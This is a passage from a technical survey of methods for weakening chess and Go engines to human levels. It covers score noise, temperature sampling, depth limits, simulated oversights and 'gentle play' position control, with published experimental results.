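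The same rating setting also produces different playing strengths in different engines. In results from the forum thread *UCI_Elo*, engines set to 1500 had measured ratings from about 1278 to 2020, with margins of error above 100 points. Ferdy ran a nine-round tournament between 16 engines set to 1200. The winner scored 8.5 points and the last-placed engine scored half a point, but equal opponents would have finished much closer together. Arasan's author, writing in *skill levels of engines Stockfish, Igel, Phalanx, Crafty* (2023), did not expect the ratings to be comparable, because each engine reduces its strength in its own way.

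### A missed mate in one

Lichess needs opponents weaker than Stockfish's lowest level, so it uses Fairy-Stockfish, a relative of Stockfish whose Skill Level goes down to −20. According to a contributor to *How strong are the stockfish levels?*, Lichess levels 1, 2 and 3 use Skill Levels −9, −5 and −1, all with a search depth of 5, and level 8 plays at full strength.

In *How does stockfish level 2 work in lichess?*, Blass describes a game in which level 2 could have given checkmate on move 41 by playing its rook to h8, but played it to h3 and later lost to a beginner. Blass suspected a random move. He ruled out the limits on time and depth because finding a mate in one takes hardly any search. Another participant, tapio, had seen low levels fail to take a free queen and miss a mate in one.

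Ordinary score noise cannot produce this mistake. Vincent Lejeune pointed out in Evert's thread that an engine with a random bonus of up to two pawns either way will never miss a mate, because a mate's score is too far above everything else. Stockfish at level 0 won't miss one either, because it scores a forced mate at well over 100 pawns, and a sixteenth of the gap between that and an ordinary score is more than six pawns, far more than the noise can make up.

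Negative levels are different, if Fairy-Stockfish uses the same formula for them. At level −5, the weakness is 130, which is more than the divisor of 128. The formula then more than cancels the gap in score between an inferior move and the best one, giving the inferior move a net bonus of 1/64 of that gap. This bonus is tiny for ordinary errors, so the engine chooses almost evenly among its four candidates. For a move that misses mate, the bonus is at least 1.5 pawns. The noise can add only about one pawn to the mating move, so the mating move loses to any candidate that does not force mate. On this reading, the rook move on move 41 was not bad luck, because the engine would pass up the mate every time it had such an alternative.

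The same calculation applies to tapio's other example, in which a free queen is on offer and three of the four candidate moves ignore it. Level −5 would take the queen about 14% of the time, compared with 25% for a purely random choice among the four. At level −1, which is Lichess level 3, the weakness is 122 and better moves keep a small advantage, so it should never miss a mate in one. Giving both levels the same position repeatedly would test this prediction.

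### Temperature and visit counts

Engines that use Monte Carlo tree search normally play the move with the most visits. A weakened version draws a move at random according to

$$P(i) = \frac{N_i^{\,z}}{\sum_j N_j^{\,z}}$$

where $N_i$ is the number of visits to move $i$. The exponent $z$ is the inverse of the temperature, so a lower $z$ makes the choice more random. At $z = 1$ the probabilities equal the shares of visits. At $z = 0$ every move is equally likely, and below zero the engine favours the moves it visited least. As $z$ grows very large, the engine returns to its normal play.

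Suppose a search of 1,000 visits gives four moves 800, 150, 40 and 10 visits.

| Visits | z = 2 | z = 1 | z = 0.5 | z = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 96.4% | 80% | 56.5% | 25% |
| 150 | 3.4% | 15% | 24.5% | 25% |
| 40 | 0.2% | 4% | 12.6% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 1% | 6.3% | 25% |

A 1% chance per move adds up over a game. Over 40 similar positions, an engine at $z = 1$ plays the least visited move at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^{40}$, or 33%. The probability is about 93% at $z = 0.5$ and 0.6% at $z = 2$. If that move loses a piece, almost every game at $z = 0.5$ includes such a loss, even though the engine still plays its most visited move more than half the time.

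The rarely visited moves are a particular problem because tree search occasionally tries neglected moves just to check them, so even a terrible move may have ten visits. A real position also has more than one such move. At $z = 0.5$, twenty moves with ten visits each would have a combined weight of 63, more than twice that of a move with 800 visits.

### Discarding the least visited moves

*On Strength Adjustment for MCTS-Based Programs* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) traces the visit-count rule to work by Sephton and colleagues in 2015 on the game Lords of War. Sephton and colleagues varied $z$ from 1 to 6, which changed the program's strength by only about 100 Elo points. To keep out the worst moves, they suggested drawing from a fixed number of top candidates. Like Stockfish's four candidates, such a list still includes bad moves when only one move is any good.

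Wu and colleagues instead have the engine discard every move with fewer visits than a set fraction of the top move's count, and draw from the rest. With a fraction of 0.1, the cut-off in the example above is 80 visits, so the engine discards the moves with 40 and 10 visits. At $z = 0.5$, it then plays the top move 70% of the time and the move with 150 visits 30% of the time. The number of moves left to draw from depends on the position. When recapturing is the only good reply to a capture, nearly all the visits go to the recapture, so every other move falls below the cut-off and the engine recaptures whatever the value of $z$.

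They tested the rule in ELF OpenGo, a superhuman Go program, at one second per move. Each version played 250 games against a version with $z = 0$ and the same threshold.

| z | Share of games won | Elo relative to the unweakened program |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.4% | −153 |
| 1 | 91.2% | −237 |
| 0 | 50.0% | −644 |
| −1 | 21.6% | −868 |
| −2 | 12.4% | −983 |

The rating falls by 830 points between $z = 2$ and $z = −2$, almost in a straight line, with a typical deviation of about 48 points. Equal steps in $z$ therefore give roughly equal steps in strength, which makes the setting easy to use. Much higher thresholds left fewer than two candidate moves on average, so changing $z$ had little effect. With much lower thresholds, the rating fell quickly and neighbouring values of $z$ became hard to tell apart.

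A predictable setting also lets the program adapt to its opponent. Wu and colleagues lowered $z$ after each win and raised it after each loss, in steps that began at about 100 Elo points and shrank to about 8. Against five opponents of very different strengths, the adjusting program won between 43.4% and 54.8% of its games, compared with between 5.6% and 87.6% for a program fixed at $z = 0$.

The threshold limits how weak the program can become. Even when it always plays the least visited of the surviving moves, its rating falls by only 1,088 points. Wu and colleagues expected the full program to have a rating between 4000 and 5000 on the scale used for AlphaGo's successors, so its weakest version would still be around 3000 or higher. They put the difference between a Go beginner and a top professional at about 3,000 points. The method can therefore lower the rating by just over a third of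 that difference, which leaves such a strong program far above beginners. To go lower, an operator would have to relax the threshold, which would let the absurd moves back in, or start with a weaker program.

Wu and colleagues also argue theoretically that the threshold guarantees a minimum quality. They assume that a move's strength is proportional to some power of its visits. Under this assumption, a move with at least a tenth of the top move's visits can be worse than the top move by no more than a fixed amount. Curves based on the assumption fit their measured ratings with an error of about 40 points. The threshold does not guarantee that a person would play the moves it allows.

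### Temperature as a kind of noise

Drawing moves by lot looks different from adding noise to scores, but mathematically the two are the same. Take the logarithm of each move's visits, multiply it by $z$, and call the result $a_i$. Then add a random amount $G_i$ to each, drawn separately from what statisticians call the Gumbel distribution, and play the move with the highest total. A program can produce a Gumbel number from a uniform random number $U$ between 0 and 1 as $G = -\ln(-\ln U)$. The probability that a Gumbel number is below $x$ is $e^{-e^{-x}}$. Move $i$ wins if its total takes some value $x$ and all the other totals are lower, so adding up over all values of $x$ gives

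$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-(x-a_i)}\, e^{-e^{-x}\sum_j e^{a_j}}\,dx = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}} = \frac{N_i^{\,z}}{\sum_j N_j^{\,z}}$$

This is the temperature rule. The last step holds because $e^{a_i}$ is $N_i^{\,z}$ when $a_i = z \ln N_i$.

In the example with 800 and 10 visits, the logarithms are 6.68 and 2.30, so the better move leads by 4.38. A Gumbel number typically varies by about 1.28 around its average, so the noise rarely lifts the worse move above the better one. Halving $z$ halves the lead to 2.19 and leaves the noise unchanged. Stockfish's Skill Level weakens the engine in the same way, since most of its effect comes from shrinking the gaps between moves before adding the noise.

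The methods differ mainly in how large the noise can get. Schröder's bonus never exceeds two pawns, so it cannot cause an error larger than that. Gumbel noise has no upper limit, so at any positive temperature every move with at least one visit has some chance of being played. Temperature therefore needs a separate safeguard, such as the threshold, while the limit on uniform noise already provides one. The shape of the noise affects how often large errors occur relative to small ones, but not which errors the engine evaluates as larger.

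### Large errors and tempting errors

Apart from purely random moves, all these methods base the probability of a mistake on the strong engine's assessment of it, so two moves with the same score, or the same number of visits, are equally likely. For human players, the probability depends on how hard the mistake is to see. In Evert's thread, a programmer called kbhearn objects to Ferdy's error margins on these grounds, arguing that strong players also make potentially large blunders, but less obvious ones than weaker players make.

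According to kbhearn, a complete beginner often forgets to move a piece that is under attack. A slightly better player miscounts a series of exchanges, and a player above that level overlooks a simple two-step tactic, such as the removal of a defending piece. Stronger players may miss an attack that begins with a sacrifice, and very strong ones can still go wrong in long combinations. Any of these oversights may lose a whole piece, so limiting the size of an engine's errors does not separate a beginner's mistakes from a master's.

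Even a beginner's blunder usually has a purpose. A beginner who leaves a piece under attack is typically trying to do something else, such as bring out another piece or start an attack. An engine may lose the same amount, say five pawns' worth of material, by moving a developed piece back to its starting square while another piece is under attack. An engine that adds noise to its scores is equally likely to play either move, because both have the same score, even though only the beginner's move looks like an honest attempt to play well.

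Sampling by visit count is slightly better at favouring plausible mistakes over pointless ones. A move to which the policy network assigns a high probability collects visits until the search finds the refutation, and it keeps them afterwards. A plausible mistake can therefore have more visits than a pointless move that loses just as much, and temperature sampling will choose it more often. But a network trained on games against itself assigns high probabilities to different moves from those that tempt a club player, and the share of visits that goes to refuted moves shrinks as the total number of visits grows.

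Evert had noticed the difference while watching a child play an old hand-held chess computer. The computer sometimes left an attacked piece in place or captured a defended pawn, but these mistakes did not look blatant. Evert's most promising imitation was the program without search that had beaten the random evaluator. Its moves looked reasonably natural because it favoured captures, checks and central squares, which also attract human beginners. Oddly, though, it neither pursued checkmate nor rescued pieces under attack.

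Pawel Koziol took obviousness into account more directly in the engine Rodent, and described the method in Madsen's thread. Rodent leaves its scores mostly alone and makes the search skip certain moves, as a player might overlook them. Above a target rating of 999, the search never skips a capture of the piece that has just moved. Above 1199 it never skips a capture by a pawn, above 1399 a promotion to a queen, and above 1499 an escape from check. At higher ratings, the skipped moves are also deeper in the search. Rodent then plays the best move according to this incomplete search, so its mistakes result from the moves it skipped.

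Levels that could miss an escape from check tended to launch unsound sacrificial attacks, presumably because they did not see how the opponent's king would get away. Koziol managed to calibrate the method at only two ratings, 2000 and 2200. The same setting also produced different ratings depending on the engine's playing style. At the weaker levels, versions with a strong bias towards attacking or defending the king clearly outperformed balanced ones.

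## Limiting how far the engine looks ahead

Rodent weakens its search by leaving out individual moves. A simpler and more common method is to stop the whole search early. The programmer can cap the search depth, the thinking time, the number of positions the engine examines or, in Monte Carlo tree search, the number of visits. The engine then plays the best move it has found. Stockfish's Skill Level also cuts the depth, but it adds noise as well, so it does not show the effect of a limit alone.

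Flick and colleagues note that a time limit makes an engine's strength depend on the hardware. Stockfish considers about 1.5 moves per turn at depth 50. At that rate, a computer twice as fast searches about 1.7 turns deeper in the same time. A player who buys a faster phone therefore gets a stronger opponent at the same setting. Limiting depth or the number of positions searched avoids this.

### What a limit removes and what it leaves

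An engine that stopped searching at its limit would misjudge many positions. If the last move it looked at was a queen capturing a defended pawn, it would count the pawn and miss the loss of the queen. Engines therefore follow captures beyond the limit until none are worth making. AI Factory's article on its chess program Treebeard describes how a program without this capture search sacrifices one piece after another when it is about to lose its queen. Each sacrifice forces a reply and delays the loss of the queen by two turns, pushing it past the end of the search, so the program counts only the smaller loss. Programmers call this the horizon effect.

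Capture search makes the moves sensible again, but too strong for a beginner. According to AI Factory, a program with capture search generally plays above the average human level even at a depth of 1. It finds every piece it can win through a straightforward series of captures.

The limit also doesn't change how the engine judges positions, and in modern engines that judgement accounts for much of the strength. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) measured how much searching Stockfish needs to play as well as Leela with 400 visits per move. Stockfish had to examine about 81,000 positions when it scored them with a neural network, and about 4.1 million, or 50 times as many, when it used its older, hand-written scoring rules. A current engine may therefore still play well under a limit that made an older one weak.

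*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) limited Leela to 1,500 positions per move to save time, and still estimated its strength at about 3050 on a human scale. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) note in *Chessformer* that networks trained to copy a strong engine's judgements can reach grandmaster strength even without any search.

### A trap on either side of the limit

AI Factory's example of a human mistake is falling into the Fajarowicz trap, from the Budapest Gambit opening. After five moves each, Black has a knight on e4 and a bishop on d6. White's queen is on d1, where only the king guards it. Black's queen faces it along the d-file, with only the bishop in between.

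Suppose White now advances a pawn to g3. Black's knight captures the pawn on f2. If White's king takes the knight, the king no longer guards the queen. Black's bishop then captures the pawn on g3 with check, which opens the file between the two queens. White has to answer the check, and Black then takes White's queen. Black has given up at most a knight and a bishop, worth six pawns, for a queen and two pawns, worth eleven.

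An engine that looks at every move to a depth of 3, and after that follows only captures and answers to checks, finds the whole trick and rejects the pawn move. The first three turns are the pawn advance, the knight's capture and the king's recapture, and every later move is a capture or an answer to a check.

The same trap works if White plays the harmless-looking pawn move a3 instead. The bishop then gives its check by moving to the empty square g3. This is a quiet move on the fourth turn, one turn past the limit, so the engine never considers it. It calculates that the king wins a knight for a pawn and accepts a3 as safe. At a depth of 4 it would find this version too.

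For a person, the two versions are nearly the same problem, because a player who knows that the king must keep guarding the queen will avoid both. People rarely miss an attack on their queen that is already on the board, but AI Factory argues that they easily miss one that would arise several turns later, because the position becomes harder to imagine. Their chance of an oversight grows gradually the further ahead the attack is, and it is higher for a remote bishop than for a piece that has just moved next to its target. The engine never misses a tactic within its limit and almost always misses one that is a turn longer.

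A short horizon can also stop an engine from winning a game it has almost won. Kennedy (2018), in *ChallengeMate*, built a program that plays worse when it is ahead, partly by cutting its search depth. It played 30 games against each of 12 computer opponents, and on average won about 9 of the 30 and drew about 14. Kennedy suspects that when the program was about to deliver checkmate, it cut its depth so far that it could no longer find the mate and let the opponent escape. The program also made more deliberate errors when ahead, so the depth limit may not be the only cause.

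### Too few visits

Programs with tree search develop similar gaps when they get too few visits. Wu and colleagues give the example of the ladder, one of the most basic patterns in Go, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board. Every reply is forced, so the outcome can depend on a single stone near the far edge. A human beginner can learn to follow the diagonal by eye. A program often has to search the ladder move by move, so with a small search it can lose stones that a novice would know how to handle.

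Strength also falls unevenly as visits decrease, so an operator cannot create evenly spaced difficulty levels by spacing the visit counts evenly. Wu and colleagues, citing Sephton and colleagues, report that playing strength is not proportional to the number of visits and drops catastrophically below a certain threshold. A likely reason is that tree search has to try a move before it can compare it with others. With 1,000 visits and 30 legal moves, it can test every move and still study the best ones closely, but with 20 visits it cannot try them all. A program with a good policy network should suffer less, because the network's first choice is already a decent move.

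Depth may be easier to control. Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025), in *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, cite experiments in which the Houdini engine's rating rose roughly in a straight line with depth, up to a depth of 20. They consider estimates of rating from depth much less certain at the very low depths that matter for weak players.

### The attenuation problem

The trap shows how a depth limit can produce unnatural play, but it is a single position chosen for the purpose. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* tested depth limits on ordinary games. The paper examines what it calls the attenuation problem, which is whether weakening an AI system by turning down one simple quantity, such as search depth or the amount of training, brings its behavior closer to that of weaker humans or moves it further away.

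The researchers sorted Lichess games into nine groups by player rating, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, and drew 10,000 games from each. Both players in a game belonged to the same group. The researchers removed the first ten turns, which players often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left. That left about 500,000 positions per group. In each position, they compared the human's move with Stockfish's choice at every depth from 1 to 15.

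They ran the same comparison with eight versions of Leela, saved at different points in its training. Leela starts out playing random moves and learns by playing against itself, so early versions are weak because they have learned little. The version numbers in the table are ratings on Leela's internal scale and do not correspond to human ratings.

| Program | Highest move-matching accuracy | Group it matched best |
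|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 9 | 39.8% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 11 | 40.6% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela 1000 | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela 1600 | 31.4% | 1100 |
| Leela 2200 | 37.1% | 1100 |
| Leela 2700 | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela 3200 | 46.0% | 1900 |

Every depth of Stockfish matched the moves of the 1900 group best. If a depth limit imitated lower skill, the shallow versions would have matched weaker players best, but the strongest version was the best predictor even of weak players' moves. Depth 15 matched the 1900 group 5 percentage points more often than it matched the 1100 group. Across all depths and groups, accuracy stayed between 33% and 41%. Depth 5 did worse than depth 1, and depths 11 to 15 scored almost alike, although they differ considerably in playing strength.

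Search depth changes the engine's moves a great deal. Stockfish at depth 1 and Stockfish at depth 15 chose the same move in only 45% of positions. Two versions of Maia, a network that the same researchers trained on human games, agreed in 65% of positions, even though one had learned from players rated 1100 and the other from players rated 1900. Going from depth 1 to depth 15 changes more of Stockfish's moves than people seem to change over 800 rating points, but brings its moves hardly any closer to theirs.

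Leela's curves were nearly flat. Version 2700 matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. The weakest versions did slightly better on the weakest players, so in this respect reducing training imitates low skill better than reducing depth. But the differences between versions were far larger than the differences between groups of players, so no version corresponded to a particular level of human skill. The researchers concluded that Stockfish gets stronger and weaker in ways largely unrelated to how humans do.

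Some of the matches come from positions where almost anyone would play the same move. Leela's accuracy rose with the gap between the best and second-best moves, which is large when, for example, the only good move is to recapture a piece. An accuracy of 40% is therefore weak evidence that an engine plays like a person. Stockfish's accuracy may also rise from 1100 to 1900 partly because higher-rated players are easier to predict. Siu and Istead (2026) found in *UniMaia* that a program trained on human games also predicts higher-rated players more accurately, probably because their moves are less erratic. But this cannot be the whole explanation, since the early versions of Leela matched the lowest-rated players best.

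### Tests with newer engines

Siu and Istead repeated part of the Leela test with five newer networks, which chose their moves without search. On the 11.3 million positions released with the 2020 study, the networks matched 42.9% to 43.5% of human moves, while programs trained on human games matched 51% to 57%. The network that matched the most human moves was half the size of the largest, so a bigger network did not necessarily play more like the humans.

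Siu and Istead also used other collections of games, which give a rough idea of how the match varies with the players' level. One of the Leela networks matched 34% of moves by Lichess players rated 900 to 1100, 40% in a mixed collection of Lichess games and 51% in games played on a physical board, many of them from tournaments. Allie, the program from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, learned from human games and takes the players' ratings into account. It matched 48%, 55% and 55% on the same three collections. The collections differ in more than the players' strength, but Leela's much steeper rise suggests that a current engine without search still plays more like strong players than weak ones.

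Looking ahead seems to help a program play like a human only when the human is very strong. In 2020, adding just ten steps of tree search to Maia lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points, which suggested that looking ahead makes a program less human. One version of Allie sets the length of its search by predicting how long a human would think about the move. It predicts human moves better than the version without search, but only for players rated 2300 or more.

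In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) supplied Stockfish's scores for the most likely moves to a network that predicts human moves. In blitz games by players rated over 3000 on Lichess, where ratings run higher than official ones, the network's accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. Carlson compared results with and without the engine's scores and attributed the gain to the search. Searching to depth 21 instead of 14 made little difference. Below 2800 the gain almost vanished, but in that range Carlson supplied engine scores only for the slower games, a small part of the data. The result therefore does not show that calculation is irrelevant at lower levels.

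Carlson recalls a classic finding by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot that chess masters calculate little more than weaker players do. Later research found that their advantage lies in perception, meaning that they notice the right moves to consider. If that is correct, it would explain much of why weakened engines play unnaturally, because a depth limit reduces an engine's calculation but leaves intact its knowledge of good positions, which is where masters and club players differ most.

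*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) points out that move-matching accuracy is a limited measure of playing style. Cerioli and colleagues offer another way to compare engines and people. They represented each position as a network, with links for pieces that attack or defend one another and for contested empty squares. As a measure of tension on the board, they used the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, the table that records which points are linked. This number grows as the links become denser.

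They added up the tension over the first 150 turns of each game and compared Stockfish at depths 1 to 5 with Lichess players of the same estimated rating. The engine's total was consistently higher, which they interpret as a sign that people simplify positions while the engine keeps up its threats. They describe the ratings they assigned to the five depths as coarse approximations. The engine games also began with openings from games between top players. These openings tend to produce tense positions, so they may explain part of the difference.

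### Searching where a person would look

A programmer can also change which lines the engine examines, rather than cutting the search off at a fixed depth. AI Factory says it did this with Treebeard, the engine in one of its mobile apps. Treebeard analyses each position in unusual detail and gets through only about 150,000 per second, compared with one or two million for a conventional engine. It makes up for this by examining far fewer lines.

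Treebeard gives every move an interest value, which is roughly the probability that the move matters. It multiplies these values along each line and abandons the line when the product becomes too small. If a lively move has a value of 0.8, a pointless one has a value of 0.2, and the cutoff is 0.05, the search stops after two pointless moves in a row, whose product is 0.04, but can follow a series of 13 lively moves. The program therefore searches forcing lines deeply and dull ones only briefly, which is closer to how people search.

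Running on a phone, Treebeard is about as strong as a human master, which is still too strong for most users, so AI Factory also simulates oversights. Before each search, the program gives every square a random number that determines how easily it overlooks a threat there. It keeps these numbers throughout the search, since otherwise it might notice in one line what it had missed in another. The program then lowers the chance of an oversight if the target is a king or queen, if several pieces attack it, or if the attacker has just moved. It raises the chance if the attacker is far away or if a defending piece has become pinned. The chance also rises the further ahead the threat lies, and AI Factory considers this depth probably the most important factor. Once the chance passes a threshold, the program ignores captures on that square.

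In the version of the Fajarowicz trap with the pawn on g3, Treebeard without these oversights detects the double sacrifice immediately, even at a very low level. With them, it searches to the same depth and examines the same number of positions, but misses that the bishop's capture exposes the queen. AI Factory calculated that random noise in the scores would have to reach three-quarters of a pawn to cause the same mistake, and that this much noise would ruin the rest of the program's play.

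With its search depth unchanged, the weakened program won between 15% and 40% of its games, depending on the setting. The oversights therefore reduce its strength, but this doesn't establish that its mistakes resemble a human's. AI Factory concedes that it has no formal way of proving the resemblance, and it reports no move-matching test. It cites the app's popularity, which peaked at over a million games a day, and reviews that praise the program as an opponent, but players may like the app for other reasons. The method also doesn't weaken the program enough to give complete beginners a chance of winning, so AI Factory makes the lowest levels play much more randomly.

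## Steering the game towards a close loss

The methods described so far set an engine's weakness before the game starts, or at most change it between games. A strong human playing against a child watches the score and adjusts during the game, making a few loose moves when the child falls behind and trying harder when the child catches up. When a program does this, researchers call it position control. Kennedy's chess program, which played worse when it was ahead, was a crude version. The most careful work is on Go, mostly by one group at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology.

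In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid and try to surround territory, which they count in points. White gets extra points for moving second, usually including a half point to prevent ties. Weaker amateurs hold kyu ranks, which count down to 1 kyu as players improve, and stronger amateurs hold dan ranks, which count up from 1 dan. Players usually make up for a difference in strength by giving the weaker player extra stones at the start. But in *Position Control and Production of Various Strategies for Deep Learning Go Programs*, Fan, Shi and colleagues (2019) point out that an intermediate player has no chance against the best programs even with nine extra stones, and that a handicap can spoil the fun.

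### What the opponent should not notice

*Production of Various Strategies and Position Control for Monte-Carlo Go* (Ikeda and Viennot, 2013) begins with how strong people play against weak ones. Many amateurs, especially children, play mainly to win. A professional at shogi, or Japanese chess, told Ikeda and Viennot that winning 2 games and losing 13 was a reasonable record against a group of children. But the children should believe they won because they played well, so they must not realise that their opponent is controlling the game. A strong player would give this away by offering no resistance, or by playing well throughout and then making a terrible move to level the score. The strong player should also win now and then, for instance after the weaker player makes an obvious mistake.

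Since a natural move has no formal definition, Ikeda and Viennot describe four ways a move can look unnatural. It may create a bad shape, a local pattern of stones that even novices know to avoid. It may come in the wrong order, as when a player breaks off an exchange halfway to make an equally valuable move elsewhere. It may be clearly too small, gaining a little on one side while a large corner is still open. Or it may be too advanced, so that a weaker player mistakes a good move for a deliberate bad one, which means an engine can look unnatural even when it is playing its best.

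### Gentle play

Their program, Nomitan, held a rank of 2 dan on the Go server KGS. For each move it computes a win rate by tree search. A separate model, which they fitted to the games of strong players, gives the probability that such a player would choose the move. This selection probability stands in for naturalness. The "gentle play" algorithm combines the two numbers as follows:

1. Search as usual, but spread the search widely enough to get reliable win rates for inferior moves too.
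2. If the best move's win rate is more than 10 percentage points above the second best, play the best move.
3. If the best move's win rate is below 30%, play it, so that the program does not collapse without a fight.
4. If the best win rate is between 30% and an upper limit, such as 45%, consider the moves within 5 percentage points of the best and play the one with the highest selection probability.
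5. If the best win rate is above the upper limit, give ground. Play the move with the lowest win rate among those that look natural enough. A move less than 3 percentage points worse than the best needs a selection probability over 5%. The requirement rises to 10% for a gap of 3 to 4 points, 20% for 4 to 6 and 40% for 6 to 8. If no inferior move qualifies, play the best one.

Ikeda and Viennot illustrate the rules with five candidate moves.

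| Move | Win rate | Selection probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 54% | 15% |
| B | 51% | 25% |
| C | 49% | 15% |
| D | 48% | 25% |
| E | 38% | 30% |

The best move leads the second by only 3 percentage points, so step 2 does not apply. If the upper limit is 60%, the best win rate of 54% falls within the target range. Moves A, B and C are within 5 points of the best, and B has the highest selection probability of the three, so the program plays B. (The paper's text asks for a gap of "at least" 5%, but the example makes sense only if 5% is the maximum. Otherwise the program would play E and lose 16 points.)

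If the upper limit is 45%, the program is too far ahead and looks for a worse move. B gives up 3 points and passes easily. C gives up 5 points and fails because its selection probability is not over 20%. D gives up 6 points and passes with a selection probability of 25%. E gives up far more than 8 points, so the rules exclude it, although strong players would choose it most often. The program plays D, which has the lowest win rate of the remaining moves.

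### Results against people

For the main experiment, Ikeda and Viennot set the target range at 35% to 55% and multiplied the permitted gaps by a factor $c$. With $c = 0.8$, the effect is mild. With $c = 2.5$, the program may give up almost 20 percentage points in a single move if the selection probability is above 40%. Each version played about 100 games against people on KGS, on a small 13×13 board. The table shows the share of games the program won.

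| Version | Against 2 dan and stronger | Against 2 kyu to 1 dan | Against 3 kyu and weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength | 77% | 80% | 92% |
| 8% of the thinking time | 67% | 52% | 91% |
| Mild gentle play | 29% | 52% | 82% |
| Intermediate gentle play | 5% | 42% | 61% |
| Strong gentle play | 0% | 14% | 36% |

Cutting the thinking time to 8% made Nomitan much weaker against the middle group but had almost no effect on its results against the weakest players, who were no match for it either way. Ikeda and Viennot did not cut the time further because the program would then have made obvious local mistakes. Gentle play also works against weak players because it gives back a lead whenever the program has one. The strong version won only 36% of its games against them.

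But gentle play doesn't fully adapt to the opponent. If it did, each version would win about half its games in every column. The strong version lost all 14 games against players of 2 dan or above, probably because it gave away small leads it could not win back from a good opponent. An operator therefore still has to choose $c$ to suit the opponent, but KGS did not tell the program its opponents' ranks.

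Ikeda and Viennot then asked ten players, from 15 kyu to 4 dan, to look for unnatural moves in game records. Each reviewed one game in which White used gentle play and one in which White used a naive version that ignored selection probability. Each record stopped after 60 moves, about 30 of them White's. The reviewers marked an average of 1.9 unnatural moves in the gentle games and 5.2 in the naive ones, or about one White move in 16 compared with one in 6. All ten marked fewer in the gentle game.

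The reviewers knew that White was a strong player holding back, which probably made them more suspicious than an ordinary opponent would be. The experiment therefore supports the claim that gentle play looks more natural than the naive version, but does not test whether an opponent would notice the steering. For the games on KGS, Ikeda and Viennot report only who won.

### The same method in a stronger program

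Nomitan played at the level of a good amateur. Shi, Fan and colleagues applied gentle play to a stronter program, Leela Zero, in *Position Control and Production of Various Strategies for Game of Go* (2021). Leela Zero is based on DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learns by playing against itself. They trained a version for the 13×13 board and used Ray, an older program of Nomitan's type, as the weaker player. At full strength, Leela Zero won all 30 test games against Ray.

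Leela Zero normally searches bad moves so little that its win-rate estimates for them are unreliable, so the researchers made it explore more widely and excluded moves with fewer than 100 visits.

Leela Zero also tends to play far from the opponent's last move, and a beginner whose attack gets no reply may find that strange. Shi and colleagues therefore multiplied the selection probability of nearby moves by up to 1.5 and that of the most distant moves by 0.1. They left the probabilities unchanged when the program had no stones near the opponent's last move. The average distance between Leela Zero's moves and the opponent's previous move fell from 3.16 to 2.33 grid spaces, compared with 2.65 for Ray.

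The third change stopped the program from choosing a much less natural move just to lower its win rate slightly. In one game, Black invaded White's corner. The obvious reply had a win rate of 69.7% and a selection probability of 40%, while a move on the far side of the board had 69.0% and 13.9%. The original rule chose the distant move because its win rate was 0.7 percentage points lower. The new rule subtracts a fraction of the selection probability from the win rate before comparing moves. With a fraction of 0.1, the obvious reply scores 69.7 − 4.0 = 65.7 and the distant move scores 69.0 − 1.4 = 67.6. The obvious reply now has the lower score, so the program plays it.

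Ray won 37% of 500 games with only the first change and $c = 1.5$. With all three changes, it won 48% at $c = 2.5$ and 73% at $c = 3.5$.

Nine players, from 8 kyu to 8 dan, reviewed the first 60 moves of 15 games in random order, without knowing which version had played which. They found an average of 2.29 unnatural moves per game in a naive version that always chose the move with a win rate closest to 50%, compared with 1.27 in the version with one change and 1.22 in the version with all three. So most of the improvement came from the rules of 2013, while the later changes let the program lose more often without looking less natural. Shi and colleagues warn against comparing these counts with the earlier 1.9 and 5.2, because the reviewers and programs were different. They also note that Ray sometimes plays unnatural, overaggressive moves, so the results might differ against human opponents.

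### Why greater strength made the task harder

Gentle play depends on win rates, and a win rate means something different in a stronger program. Nomitan and Ray estimate it by playing the position out to the end many times with partly random moves. The randomness in these playouts hides small leads, especially early in the game. Leela Zero's network evaluates the position directly and often gives one side a win rate above 80% in the opening. *PGD* (2022), which introduces a dataset of professional Go games, describes the same problem in early programs of this type, whose win rates fluctuate dramatically when the score is close.

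A simple model shows why this upsets the thresholds. Suppose that a program expects to finish $m$ points ahead, and that the final margin varies around this value along a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Its win rate is then

$$\text{win rate} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\sigma$ is 20 points, a lead of 2 points gives a win rate of 54%, which is inside the target range of 35% to 55%. If $\sigma$ is 5 points, the same lead gives 66%, and the program starts giving ground. Returning the two points would cost it 4 percentage points in the first case and 16 in the second.

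Shi and colleagues observed this behaviour in Leela Zero, which often rated a small opening advantage as large and played strange moves to get rid of it. They suggest steering less in the opening, where people notice strange moves most easily.

### Losing by half a point

In the endgame the uncertainty almost disappears. With $\sigma$ at a quarter of a point, a program that expects to win by half a point has a win rate of 98%, and one that expects to lose by half a point has 2%. Human coaches often aim to lose by half a point or a point and a half, which they can do by playing a move worth one point less than the best. In an engine that judges moves by win rate, this small concession counts as a huge mistake. If every alternative loses by half a point, step 2 of gentle play makes the program choose the winning move.

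*Improvement of Move Naturalness for Playing Good-Quality Games with Middle-Level Players* (Hsueh and Ikeda, 2024) describes a simple trick for this, used with two older methods. It adds four imaginary points to the program's score. A real win by half a point then counts as a win by 4.5, and a real loss by half a point counts as a win by 3.5. Both have win rates near 100%, so the search no longer neglects the losing move.

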